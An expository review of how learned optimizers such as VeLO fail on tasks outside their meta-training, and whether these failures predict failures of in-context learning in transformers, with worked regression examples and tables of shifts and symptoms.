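# What failures of learned optimizers reveal about the robustness of inner learning algorithms

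## Learned optimizers and in-context learning: the background

A learned optimizer is a small neural network that trains other neural networks. At each training step, it takes in measurements of how the training is going and outputs a change for each weight, a job usually done by a formula such as gradient descent. In-context learning is a large language model's ability to get better at a task when its prompt contains a few worked examples, without any change to its weights. In both cases, the learning procedure was itself learned in training, not written by a person. Learned optimizers often fail on problems unlike those they were trained on, and a decade of papers documents how. Whether these failures are a guide to in-context learning is an open question, and even stating it properly requires some knowledge of how both work.

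### Replacing the update rule

A neural network has a list of weights, $\theta$, and a loss, $L(\theta)$, which is a number that is high when the network's answers are bad. The gradient, $\nabla L(\theta)$, gives for each weight how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction, and then does it again:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

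Here $t$ counts the steps, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets their length. Adam, the most familiar refinement, keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients and their squares, and uses them to rescale that weight's step. People designed these rules by hand.

In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) replace the hand-designed update rule with a neural network so that the optimizer can specialize. They cite a "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that for combinatorial problems no algorithm beats a random strategy on average over all problems, and they conclude that an optimizer can only gain by specializing to a class of problems. Training the optimizer on examples from the class should specialize it automatically. The same argument is a reason to expect it to do poorly on problems outside the class.

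Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, describe for newcomers the design on which most recent learned optimizers build. One tiny network runs separately on every weight of the target network. For each weight it receives 39 numbers, among them the current gradient, the value of the weight, running averages of the gradient over three different time spans (these averages go by the name of momentum), an average of the squared gradient, and eleven numbers that encode the step count. The numbers pass through two layers of four units each. The whole optimizer has 197 weights of its own. Out come a direction $d$ and a magnitude $m$, and the update is

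$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \lambda_1 d\, e^{\lambda_2 m}$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are constants, both 0.001, that keep the steps small. With $d = 1$ and $m = 0$ the weight moves by 0.001. For a step ten times as long at the same $d$, $m$ has to reach about 2,300.

Because the same small network is applied to every weight, it can run on a target network of any size, though not necessarily well on a large one. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison et al., 2022) gives this flexibility as a reason for the design. The VeLO optimizer itself is much larger and took about four thousand chip-months to train.

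### Two loops

Someone still has to find the 197 weights. This is meta-training, and it has two loops. The inner loop trains one target network with the optimizer as it currently stands. The outer loop then adjusts the optimizer's own weights, $\phi$, according to how well the inner training went. In slightly simplified notation, the usual objective, as Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *µLO*, state it, is

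$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{T}} \left[ \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} L_\tau(\theta_t) \right]$$

A task $\tau$ consists of a dataset, a loss function, and a network with its initial weights. $\mathcal{T}$ is the distribution from which meta-training draws its tasks, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those draws. $\theta_t$ is the target network's weights after $t$ steps under the optimizer $\phi$, and $L_\tau(\theta_t)$ is its loss with those weights. $N$ is the horizon, the number of inner steps in a run. The best optimizer is therefore the one with the lowest loss, averaged over tasks and over the steps of each run. For VeLO, Metz, Harrison and colleagues made the less common choice of scoring only the loss at the end, and they warn that with such an optimizer the loss may stall or even rise for part of a run.

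The outer loop needs a direction in which to update $\phi$, but the obvious method, backpropagating through the entire inner run, works badly. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2019) analyzes the simplest case, where only the learning rate is learned. The outer gradient there contains a product with roughly one factor for each inner step, so it can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Much of the later work instead uses evolution strategies, which perturb $\phi$ at random in several ways, train with each version, and move $\phi$ towards the perturbations that lowered the loss.

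Meta-training takes a lot of compute because each small improvement to the optimizer requires many stretches of training, so researchers keep the tasks small and the horizons short. Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained on four sets of images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, with horizons between 100 and 2,000 steps. Their tests included a 50,000-step run on full-sized photographs. Thérien and colleagues used a horizon of 1,000 steps. A learned optimizer in serious use therefore almost always works outside the conditions of its meta-training.

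Meta-generalization is how well a trained learning procedure works on tasks outside its meta-training set. In ordinary machine learning, generalization means giving right answers on new data points. Andrychowicz and colleagues observe that in meta-learning the examples are themselves whole problems, so generalization means applying what was learned on one problem to another.

### Learning from a prompt

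The term in-context learning comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. Brown and colleagues gave the model between ten and a hundred worked examples of a task, followed by one unfinished case. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with a shorter prompt, "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", which the model completes with "dog". Brown and colleagues call pretraining on text the outer loop and whatever happens inside the prompt the inner loop. They deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognizes one from training. The French prompt cannot settle this question, because any large collection of text contains many French words beside their translations.

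Regression prompts can, at least for small models. Garg and colleagues trained a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) from scratch on nothing but sequences of the form

$$x_1 \to y_1, \quad \ldots, \quad x_k \to y_k, \quad x_{\text{query}} \to \;?$$

Each $x_i$ is a list of 20 random numbers, and each $y_i$ is a weighted sum of those numbers, $y_i = w \cdot x_i$. The hidden weights $w$ stay the same within a prompt but change between prompts. The model has to give the output for the query. For example, in two dimensions, if (1, 0) gives 3 and (0, 1) gives −2, then $w$ is (3, −2), and the query (2, 1) should give 4.

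The transformer had 12 layers and 9.5 million weights, and training ran for 500,000 steps on 64 fresh prompts each. At every position in a prompt the model predicted the next output from the pairs before it, and training lowered the squared error averaged over positions and over prompts:

$$\min_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}_{w,\,x} \left[ \frac{1}{k+1} \sum_{i=0}^{k} \big( M_\psi(x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_i, y_i, x_{i+1}) - y_{i+1} \big)^2 \right]$$

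with $M_\psi$ the transformer and $\psi$ its weights. This has the same shape as the learned optimizer's objective, an average over tasks of an average over steps. Both reward quick progress up to a fixed limit, $N$ steps in one case and $k$ examples in the other, and neither contains any term for what happens after the limit.

The benchmark is least squares, the standard formula for fitting a linear function to examples: $\hat{w} = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y$, where $X$ stacks up the inputs and $y$ the outputs. (With fewer examples than dimensions, many choices of $w$ fit perfectly, and the convention is to take the smallest.) Without noise, least squares is exact from the 20th example on. On a scale where always guessing zero scores 1, Garg and colleagues' transformer had an error of 0.02 at 20 examples and 0.0006 at 40. Memorization does not explain this accuracy, because the model was trained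 on 32 million different $w$'s, and even the best of them would have left an error of about 0.2 on a new prompt. Some part of the network therefore computes $w$ from the prompt or does something just as good.

Least squares also gives the same $\hat{w}$ when the inputs and outputs are scaled together. If all the inputs are multiplied by 100, the outputs grow a hundredfold too, and the factors cancel. This matters for studying distribution shift: the problem is no harder at the new scale, so if a transformer does worse there, the fault lies in the procedure it learned.

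This is why so much of the research uses regression instead of language. The experimenter chooses the task distribution exactly, knows the best possible answer, and can change one thing at a time. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2023), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, call linear regression an "ideal test-bed" because many known algorithms solve it, which gives a list of candidates to compare with the transformer's predictions. *Context Collapse* (2026) still uses regression as a controlled setting in which to isolate the algorithm the model applies. The limitation is that these small transformers had nothing else to learn. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, point out that training on such prompts forces in-context learning to appear, whereas in language models it emerges from training on text.

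### The two side by side

| | Learned optimizer | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|
| What training adjusts | The optimizer's own weights | The weights of the whole transformer |
| Training tasks | Small networks to train, such as classifiers of tiny images | Random linear functions for the small transformers; for language models, whatever tasks occur in text |
| One inner step | One update to the target network's weights | One more example from the prompt, with no change to any weight |
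| Carried from step to step | The target network's weights and running averages of its gradients | The examples so far and the activations computed from them |
| A new task | Another architecture, dataset or loss function | Another hidden function, or another kind of question |

*Iterative Amortized Inference* (Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few papers that treat learned optimizers and in-context learning together. It splits any such system into a part that turns the task's data into some stored form and a part that answers queries from what is stored. In a learned optimizer, training shapes the first part, and the second is an ordinary network of fixed design. In in-context learning, the first part merely passes the examples along, and training shapes the transformer that answers the query. A learned optimizer therefore gets its information about a task through gradients,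 while a transformer has the examples themselves. In-context learning also lacks the explicit update rule of a learned optimizer. According to Akyürek and colleagues, its inner procedure exists only implicitly, in the transformer's weights.

### Kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the tasks or inputs met in training and those met in use. A prompt whose hidden $w$ is new to the model is not a shift if that $w$ comes from the same distribution as the training ones. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this distinction by proving an upper bound on how far an in-context predictor falls short of the best achievable performance. When the distribution of tasks changes, the bound gains a term that depends on the distance between the old distribution and the new. Under smoothness assumptions,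 this limits how much a shift can worsen performance, but it does not establish that any particular shift does so.

Five kinds of shift recur in the experiments. The simplest is a longer horizon, with more inner steps than in meta-training or more examples than in the training prompts. The second is a larger problem, meaning a wider or deeper target network. The regression transformer has no real counterpart to this second shift, because its input layer fixes the number of dimensions. Thérien and colleagues warn that changing the width, depth or number of steps can be enough to cause poor generalization.

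A third sort is a new input scale. This is a general concern because neural networks usually work robustly only on inputs that are neither very small nor very large, as Andrychowicz and colleagues noted in 2016. A fourth is a new kind of task, such as language modelling for an optimizer that has only trained image classifiers, or a curved function for a transformer that has seen only linear ones. The last is an unusual starting point. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) says that existing meta-training restarts every inner run from random initial weights, so an optimizer that takes over a half-trained network may start from a state that its own runs never produced. For a prompt, the nearest equivalent is probably an opening stretch of odd or wrong examples.

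### Mesa-optimization, and the question

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), a paper on AI safety, coined "mesa-optimization" for the case where training on some task produces a model that is itself an optimizer. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. Despite its title, the paper distinguishes mesa-optimization from learned optimizers in the sense used above, which it classes as meta-optimization because optimizing is their assigned task. In mesa-optimization, the model is assigned a different task and learns to optimize because doing so helps with that task.

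von Oswald and colleagues apply the word to in-context learning, on the strength of evidence that small transformers run something like gradient descent inside the prompt. Whether language models meet the strict definition is unsettled, and for questions of robustness it hardly matters. "Inner learning algorithm" is the safer phrase. It covers any learning procedure that arose from training, whether or not there is a search inside it.

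Such an algorithm does not inherit the strengths of the algorithm that produced it. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of research on how networks combine familiar parts into new wholes, notes that the inner procedure can differ from the outer one in its learning rate, update rule and biases. The success of gradient descent on an enormous range of problems is no evidence that a procedure it finds will work as broadly.

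So the robustness of an inner learning algorithm has to be determined separately. This is difficult for language models because their training tasks are scattered through a vast body of text and nobody can list them. With a learned optimizer, the experimenter knows every task in the meta-training set and can measure how the optimizer performs on tasks just outside it. One view is that the failures found there predict where in-context learning will fail, since both kinds of system were produced in the same way. Others hold that broad enough training eliminates the failures, that robustness depends on the structure a designer builds in beforehand, or that the two kinds of system are too different for the comparison to be very useful.

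## How learned optimizers fail outside their training tasks

All four views start from the same record of failures, reported between 2016 and 2023, mostly by the people who built the optimizers. In some cases a learned optimizer only did worse than a well-tuned alternative, and in others the training run broke. Later designs have pushed back several of the limits these failures showed.

### Early failures

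Failures appeared with the first design, which Andrychowicz and colleagues meta-trained in 2016 on small networks whose units use the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens out for large inputs. The optimizer did badly on networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Wichrowska, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, in *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize* (2017), found the same with handwritten digits. An optimizer of the 2016 design, meta-trained on a two-layer sigmoid network, did not generalize to a small convolutional network, or even to a two-layer network in which only the sigmoid was replaced with ReLU.

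Wichrowska and colleagues tried to remedy this by meta-training a new design on a varied mixture of toy problems, none of which contained neural networks: two-dimensional test functions with awkward valleys, quadratic bowls, logistic regression on random data, and versions of these with noisy or mostly missing gradients. They also drew the length of each run from a long-tailed distribution, so that some runs were long. On small image classifiers, the optimizer performed about as well as Adam.

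ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, was a harder test. The learned optimizer trained two large classifiers, Inception V3 and ResNet V2, and for the first 10,000 to 20,000 steps the loss fell about as fast as under tuned hand-designed optimizers. Then progress stopped. According to the paper's text, the loss levelled off, at about 6.5 for Inception V3, but according to a figure caption it rose again. Guessing evenly among ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives a loss of about 6.9 on the usual measure. A run that ended at step 10,000 would not have shown the failure.

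In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) meta-trained an optimizer on a much wider variety of tasks, about 6,000 in all, most of them small but real machine learning problems. They then changed one property of a target task at a time, starting from small networks for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs. When they changed the width of the network or the batch size (the number of examples used to compute each gradient), the optimizer matched Adam with the best of eight learning rates, even somewhat outside the range covered in meta-training. Further outside that range, training on CIFAR-10 diverged, meaning that the loss blew up. Performance suffered sooner when they shrank the dataset.

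In the same paper, Metz and colleagues used their optimizer to train new learned optimizers, a task unlike any in its meta-training set. It handled this unfamiliar task about as well as Adam for 10,000 steps, the length of its meta-training runs, but its results got worse when training ran longer.

### VeLO and its successes

VeLO, from 2022, was the largest attempt to eliminate such failures through scale. It uses the usual tiny network to update each weight separately, but a larger recurrent network, with 512 units and a memory that lasts from step to step, generates the tiny network's weights. One copy of the larger network runs for each tensor, a block of weights such as the matrix of one layer. It takes as input summary statistics of the tensor's weights and gradients, and indicators of whether the loss has been rising or falling. The update rule can therefore differ between layers and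 change during training. Each step is also proportional to the overall magnitude of the tensor's weights.

The user supplies a single number, the total number of steps $T$. At step $t$, the recurrent network receives nine inputs of the form

$$\tanh\!\left(10\left(\frac{t}{T} - s\right)\right)$$

with $s$ running from 0.03 to 1.1. Each input switches from about −1 to about +1 as the run passes the fraction $s$ of its length, so together they work as a clock. Meta-training found a use for the clock that nobody had programmed. Step sizes rise early and shrink towards the end, and much of the fall in the loss comes just before the finish.

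A program generated the meta-training tasks by sampling a type of network, a dataset, a size and other settings. The types included image classifiers, autoencoders, small language models and even other learned optimizers, and no image was wider than 64 pixels. The program also distorted some tasks, for example by rescaling weights, delaying gradients or lowering numerical precision. Metz and colleagues ran meta-training for about four weeks on as many as 4,000 chips and intervened three times. They moved to larger problems when they noticed overfitting to small ones. When training began to diverge on their evaluation tasks, they went back to an earlier version and doubled the number of tasks used for each update. When long runs went badly, they raised the maximum length from 20,000 steps to 200,000. They made each change because of a failure outside the tasks covered so far, so part of VeLO's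 breadth came from people noticing these failures and expanding the training to address them. They had the resources for only one such run and describe it as hard to replicate.

VeLO performed impressively on tasks close to its training tasks. The main test set has 83 small tasks that each take less than an hour on one chip. Metz and colleagues ran VeLO for 10,000 steps on each and worked out how many steps Adam, with the best of 15 learning rates, would have needed to reach the same loss. Adam needed more steps on all 83 tasks, over four times as many on about half of them, and over 16 times as many on 14%. With only one run per task, VeLO also beat NAdamW, a more elaborate relative of Adam, on more than 85% of the tasks, even though NAdamW was run with 1,000 different settings on each.

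VeLO also matched or beat tuned baselines on several tasks that its meta-training did not include: reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from photographs, speech recognition, object detection, and playing 46 Atari games with a 200-million-weight network. A new architecture or a new kind of data is therefore not enough to make it fail.

On a wider set of 109 tasks, VeLO was 3.25 times as fast as tuned Adam at the median and still 1.2 times as fast at the tenth percentile. At the fifth percentile the figure was 0.03, which means that Adam would have needed about 300 steps to reach the loss VeLO reached in 10,000. VeLO worked well on most tasks and failed badly on a few, with hardly any in between. Most of the failures were in two groups, tasks with gradients estimated by evolution strategies and tasks of training other learned optimizers. Both were a small share of the meta-training set,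 so some coverage in meta-training did not guarantee good performance either.

### Larger models

Metz and colleagues count any result that does not match a tuned baseline as a failure, which they admit is a high bar. VeLO failed by this standard on large vision transformers (transformers that classify images). It matched or beat the standard Adam recipe on the base size but fell behind on models with about 300 million and 650 million weights, most clearly on the larger one, ViT-H/14. These failures are mild, since the Adam recipe came from more than a year of hand-tuning.

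VeLO did worse on language models. When it trained a transformer with 100 million weights on 20 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, many runs diverged. The divergence was traced to activations, the numbers passed between layers, which grew without limit until the arithmetic lost precision. A tiny amount of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, fixed this. With it, VeLO beat a tuned Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, at small batch sizes and lost to it at very large ones. But the fix added a setting to tune, and VeLO was supposed to have the advantage of needing no tuning.

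Metz and colleagues think the growth occurred because the runs were so much larger than those in meta-training. The form of the update may have contributed. If every step is proportional to the size of the weights, the steps grow as the weights do. In the short runs of meta-training, such a slow drift would have done little harm. The paper does not test this explanation.

In the largest trial, VeLO was used for a single training run of a language model with 8 billion weights on 160 billion tokens. Training was unstable even with weight decay, and step for step VeLO did worse than Adafactor, which was untuned and used a quarter of the batch size. Expert tuning of the competing optimizer therefore can't explain this result. The software used for the language models may have contributed, because it forced VeLO to treat each layer separately, which cut off the communication between layers that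 the design relies on. But this restriction is unlikely to fully explain the failure, because VeLO matched tuned Adafactor on a language model with 300 million weights under the same restriction.

The paper puts the limit at roughly 500 million weights and notes that few meta-training tasks had even 5% of that number. This limit is a loose guide at best, because the 100-million-weight model diverged and the 300-million-weight model did not. Size was also an unreliable guide in a separate sweep that varied only the width of small networks. VeLO's advantage over tuned Adam held steady as transformers got wider, but it shrank for an autoencoder and an image classifier until Adam matched or outperformed VeLO. The number of weights is probably a proxy for several other things that change with it, such as the scale of the activations.

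### Longer runs

The failure on long runs gives the clearest evidence about causes, because Metz and colleagues could repair it in two ways. Before the final phase of meta-training, the optimizer had been trained on runs of at most 20,000 steps. When they tested this version on runs of up to 100,000 steps, it did well on some tasks, but on others the loss became unstable and moved up and down.

One repair was to add up the gradients from ten steps and apply the optimizer once to the total. The target network still trained on the same data, but the optimizer took only 10,000 steps, well within the range covered by its meta-training. The loss curves became steadier and ended lower, though adding up gradients also makes them less noisy, which may account for part of the improvement. The other repair was more meta-training, on runs of up to 200,000 steps, and it also worked. Both results suggest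 that the number of steps itself was a large part of the problem.

The longer meta-training raised the limit but did not remove it. VeLO loses ground to the baselines as runs approach and pass 200,000 steps. The most striking case is a graph network, a type of network for data with nodes and links, trained to predict the energies of crystals. Meta-training had included no graph networks, yet VeLO made more progress in 46,000 steps than a tuned baseline did in 184,000. It kept its lead in runs of up to about 150,000 steps. At 200,000 or more, it fell behind the baseline, and longer runs produced worse networks than shorter ones. The visible harm here came from the unfamiliar length of the runs rather than the unfamiliar kind of task.

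Metz and colleagues call VeLO unreliable past 200,000 steps and recommend the gradient-adding trick instead of longer runs. They also released a version with "guard rails" that applies the trick automatically above 150,000 steps.

### Continued training and half-trained networks

People often decide to extend a training run after seeing its results. This is awkward for VeLO because its behaviour depends on the step count set at the start. Suppose someone extends an 8,000-step run to 20,000 steps but leaves $T$ at 8,000. In meta-training, $t/T$ never exceeded 1, so the clock input with $s = 1.1$ never exceeded $\tanh(-1)$, or about −0.76. In the extended run, $t/T$ climbs to 2.5 and that input reaches +1. The recurrent network never received such a value for this input during meta-training, so nothing in meta-training determined how it should respond.

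Metz and colleagues compared four ways of continuing training from a first run into a second on 620 tasks. Each task got 20,000 steps in total, split between the two runs at a random point.

| Way of continuing | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on unchanged | Nothing; the step number passes the total | Worst of all in 52% of tasks; the loss tends to drift slowly upwards |
| Full reset | The optimizer's memory starts afresh | Second worst; often a large spike in the loss, then a slow partial recovery |
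| Reset the steps | The memory stays; the clock starts again for the second run | Best way of continuing in 25% of tasks |
| Increase the total | The memory stays; $T$ becomes the combined length | Best way of continuing in 49% of tasks |

Increasing the total number of training steps nearly made up for the interruption, as a single uninterrupted run did better in only 54% of tasks. Whether one increases the total or carries on unchanged, the network, the data and the optimizer's memory are the same, and only the optimizer's measure of training progress differs. A good part of this failure therefore comes from one number being outside its usual range, which a user who knows about it can correct.

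VeLO has more trouble with networks that are already partly trained. Metz and colleagues trained a small image classifier with Adam for 8,000 steps, then switched to VeLO for another 12,000. The loss jumped immediately, then fell. It ended lower than if Adam had continued, but higher than when VeLO trained the same network from random weights for 12,000 steps. The earlier training therefore made VeLO's final result worse, which is a serious drawback for fine-tuning, the common practice of adapting a trained network to a new task. VeLO was not meta-trained to preserve what a network has already learned.

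### Reinforcement learning and self-training

To test VeLO's limits, Metz and colleagues also tried it on reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from a reward. VeLO's meta-training had included no tasks of this kind. In the Ant task, a simulated four-legged body earns reward roughly for how far it moves in one direction. With PPO, a common method that computes gradients from the body's attempts, the body learned to walk but earned considerably less reward than with Adam at its default settings. With gradients from evolution strategies, it only learned to stand still.

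The absence of reinforcement learning from meta-training plausibly explains the PPO result. It only partly explains the evolution strategies result, since about 8% of the meta-training tasks used gradients from evolution strategies, and VeLO struggled with such gradients on ordinary tasks too.

The team also tried to use VeLO to train another VeLO from scratch on about 4,000 machines, but training quickly diverged. With the same set-up, VeLO made steady progress training the older design from 2020. They take this as a sign that the newer architecture is too different from the meta-training tasks, but the experiments were too expensive to study this carefully. They conclude that self-improving optimizers are not yet feasible.

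### An independent test

Nearly all of this comes from VeLO's own developers, who chose the tasks and the baselines. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers left at their default settings. It used four workloads from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes benchmarks: an image classifier (ImageNet), a graph network that predicts properties of molecules (OGBG), a model that predicts clicks on advertisements (Criteo), and a network that reconstructs medical scans (FastMRI).

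For each workload, the benchmark sets a target based on the best typical performance at 75% of the allowed time and measures how long each optimizer takes to reach it. Rezk and colleagues ran VeLO with $T$ set either to the number of steps that fit into the full time or to 75% of that number. Adam reached all four training-performance targets. VeLO reached only the OGBG target with the full step count and only the Criteo target with the shorter one. An optimizer that is the fastest on every workload scores 1 for training speed. Adam scored 1.00 and VeLO scored 0.19.

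They conclude that VeLO does have a setting, the total step count, and that its performance is sensitive to it. This is a fair reply to the claim that VeLO needs no tuning, but it is less telling as a contrast with Adam, because the Adam runs followed a learning-rate schedule that also needs a total step count. Adam's schedule was also set to finish at 75% of the usual number of steps, when VeLO with the full count still had much of its progress to make. Giving VeLO the shorter count removes this disadvantage, but it still missed three targets.

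On held-out data, by contrast, VeLO reached three of the four targets and Adam only one, and VeLO's speed score was 0.71 against Adam's 0.24. Rezk and colleagues suspect that this is partly luck. VeLO takes longer per step, so it completes fewer steps in the allotted time, which helps on workloads where long training leads to overfitting. When they fixed the number of steps instead of the time, VeLO scored 0.39 and Adam 0.50, although VeLO scored 0.59 when given fewer steps.

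The OGBG results show why no single comparison should be given too much weight. VeLO's developers had tried six MLCommons tasks, and OGBG was the only one where it fell short, roughly matching the median of 20 Adam trials. In the independent test, OGBG was the task where VeLO reached the lowest training loss of all six optimizers. Differences in the baselines and their tuning were enough to turn VeLO's worst task into its best. The general finding still holds that VeLO's large and consistent lead on the 83 tasks in its developers' own benchmark does not extend to bigger workloads, even against untuned optimizers.

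### Do hand-designed optimizers transfer any better?

Hand-designed optimizers have settings that someone must choose, and those that suit one task may not suit another. If Adam and its relatives also transfer badly, some of the failures above are weak evidence about the effects of learning an optimizer. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2022) ran a control for this in *Practical Tradeoffs Between Memory, Compute, and Performance in Learned Optimizers*.

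In one paper, learned optimizers were meta-trained on a single task, training a small classifier for pictures of clothing. For a while, they also got better at training a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and they beat the hand-designed optimizers in the comparison on both tasks. With further meta-training, their results kept improving on the clothing task but got worse on CIFAR-10. This meta-overfitting happened in both of the runs that the paper plots.

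As a control, Metz and colleagues tuned NAdamW in a similar way. It has eight settings, including ones for momentum, weight decay and the learning-rate schedule. They drew random combinations of these settings, picked the one that did best on the clothing task, and tested it on four other tasks. They repeated this with increasing numbers of draws. Larger searches led to worse results on an ImageNet classifier and an autoencoder, but continued to improve results on the CIFAR-10 network and a small language model.

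So any procedure tuned closely to one task can meta-overfit, not just a neural network, even if it has only eight numbers to adjust. But when the control moved from clothing to the CIFAR-10 network, the learned optimizer overfitted and NAdamW did not. This is what one would expect if a more flexible procedure has more ways to fit its training task, though a single pair of tasks is weak evidence.

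VeLO's own test set of 109 small tasks gives a second control, which favours VeLO. Scores are scaled so that Adam tuned for each task gets about 1. At the tenth percentile, VeLO scored 1.2, while Adam with a fixed learning rate of 0.001 scored 0.15. At the fifth percentile, VeLO scored 0.03 and Adam 0.09. Without tuning, VeLO is therefore much more dependable than Adam on the great majority of small tasks and worse only at the very bottom of the distribution.

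These controls weaken the evidence of failure where VeLO did only slightly worse than a carefully tuned baseline, as with the vision transformers. They don't affect the evidence where VeLO did worse than an untuned baseline, as with the 8-billion-parameter language model and the Ant task. They also don't explain why a graph network ended up worse after more training, or why the loss jumped when VeLO took over a half-trained network, because those results don't depend on how well a baseline was tuned.

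When Adam fails, users usually try a few other learning rates, but VeLO has no such setting. Metz and colleagues adapted it to one transformer by further meta-training, which raised its speed from 3.2 to 4.2 times that of Adam but took 16 chips about five days.

### The failures by kind of shift

Later work has eased some of these limits. For example, in *Meta-learning Optimizers for Communication-Efficient Learning*, Joseph, Thérien and colleagues (2023) meta-trained optimizers that combine the work of several machines. They meta-trained on only one or a few pairs of network and dataset, but got competitive results on much larger image models and on language modelling. µLO and Celo2 are later attempts to overcome the same limits.

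Most of the causes in the table are the developers' conjectures. The causes given for failures in long runs and continued training have the best support, because changing the number of optimizer steps, or only the clock, made the symptom much milder.

| Shift | Symptom | Suspected cause |
|---|---|---|
| New activation function or architecture | The 2016 design failed on ReLU and convolutional networks | Meta-training on one kind of network |
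| Longer run | Loss on ImageNet stalled or rose; VeLO's graph network got worse at 200,000 steps or more | Shorter runs in meta-training |
| Larger model | VeLO fell behind on a 650-million-weight vision transformer and was unstable on an 8-billion-weight language model | Few meta-training tasks with even 25 million weights |
| Much larger training run | Activations grew without limit in a 100-million-weight language model | Scale of the run; perhaps also steps proportional to the size of the weights |
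| Continuing past the planned end | Loss drifted upwards | Clock inputs outside their usual range |
| Half-trained network | Loss jumped at once | Random starting weights in every meta-training run |
| Reinforcement learning | Poor gait with PPO, none with evolution strategies | No such tasks in meta-training; trouble with estimated gradients |
| Training another VeLO | Quick divergence | Architecture too unlike the meta-training tasks |

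## The view that in-context learning fails in the same way

Meta-training and pretraining both reward a low average loss on the training tasks. Neither favours a procedure that also works on other tasks, unless it does better on the training tasks too. On the first view, this is enough to expect similar failures. Training fits a learning procedure to the training tasks, whether the procedure is in a 197-weight optimizer or in the layers of a transformer, and the procedure may do anything on other tasks. The studies of in-context regression that support this view seldom mention learned optimizers, so the comparison is an inference from two separate bodies of results.

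In *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023) prove that the regression predictor with the lowest expected squared error outputs the average answer given the prompt, and that for noiseless linear functions with Gaussian weights this average equals the least-squares prediction. A good enough transformer should therefore match least squares on its training prompts. But the proof covers only prompts that training can produce. On others, performance depends on the architecture, the optimizer and the loss function. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz designed their tests around prompts that are possible in training but so rare that two networks with nearly the same training loss can give quite different predictions on them.

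### The same mistake in both systems

The smallest possible learned optimizer learns only one number, the learning rate $\alpha$. Give it the smallest possible target network, with a single weight $\theta$ and the loss $L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}h(\theta - \theta^*)^2$. Here $\theta^*$ is the best value of the weight and $h$ is the curvature, which sets how steeply the loss rises on either side. The gradient is $h(\theta - \theta^*)$, so one step of gradient descent changes the error to

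$$\theta_{t+1} - \theta^* = (1 - \alpha h)(\theta_t - \theta^*)$$

Suppose every meta-training task has curvature 1. The best learning rate is then 1, which removes the whole error in one step, so no optimizer could do better on these tasks. On a task with curvature 4, the same rate multiplies the error by 1 − 4 = −3. The weight overshoots the best value and lands three times as far away on the other side. After two steps it is nine times as far away as it was at the start, and after three steps it is 27 times as far.

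For the transformer, take prompts with one-dimensional inputs, outputs $y_i = w x_i$, and many examples. Suppose that its layers start from the guess $\hat{w} = 0$ and take one gradient step on half the average squared error over the examples. The result is

$$\hat{w} = \eta \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i y_i = \eta \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i^2\right) w \approx \eta v w$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $v$ is the variance of the inputs, whose mean is zero. The curvature of this loss is $v$. If the training inputs have variance 1, the best choice is $\eta = 1$, and $\hat{w}$ comes out as $w$. When all the inputs double, the variance rises to 4 and $\hat{w}$ comes out as $4w$. The error was $-w$ before the step and is $3w$ after it, so the factor is −3 again. With $w = 2$ and a query of 2, the right answer is 4 and the model outputs 16, which is three times as far off as a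 guess of zero.

Least squares avoids this because it divides by the average of $x_i^2$, which has also grown fourfold. The trained procedure leaves out the division, which barely affected its accuracy on training prompts because the divisor was always about 1. The only real difference between the two systems here is that the optimizer repeats the mistake at every step, while a one-layer transformer makes it once.

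### What training finds in a single layer

Real training does produce a procedure like the one in the example, at least in the simplest transformers. An attention layer computes three lists of numbers from the contents of each position in the prompt, called a query, a key and a value. It then adds to each position's contents a weighted sum of the values at other positions, with larger weights where their keys better match that position's query. Ordinary attention passes the match scores through a softmax, a function that turns them into positive weights summing to 1. Linear attention uses the raw scores as weights.

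von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, prove that one linear attention layer can carry out exactly one step of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. Each example occupies one position, which holds the pair $(x_i, y_i)$. If the keys and queries pick out the $x$ part and the values pick out the $y$ part, then the position that holds the query input receives

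$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}})$$

This is the prediction of a linear model that started with all weights at zero and took one gradient step. The step size $\eta$ is part of the layer's learned matrices.

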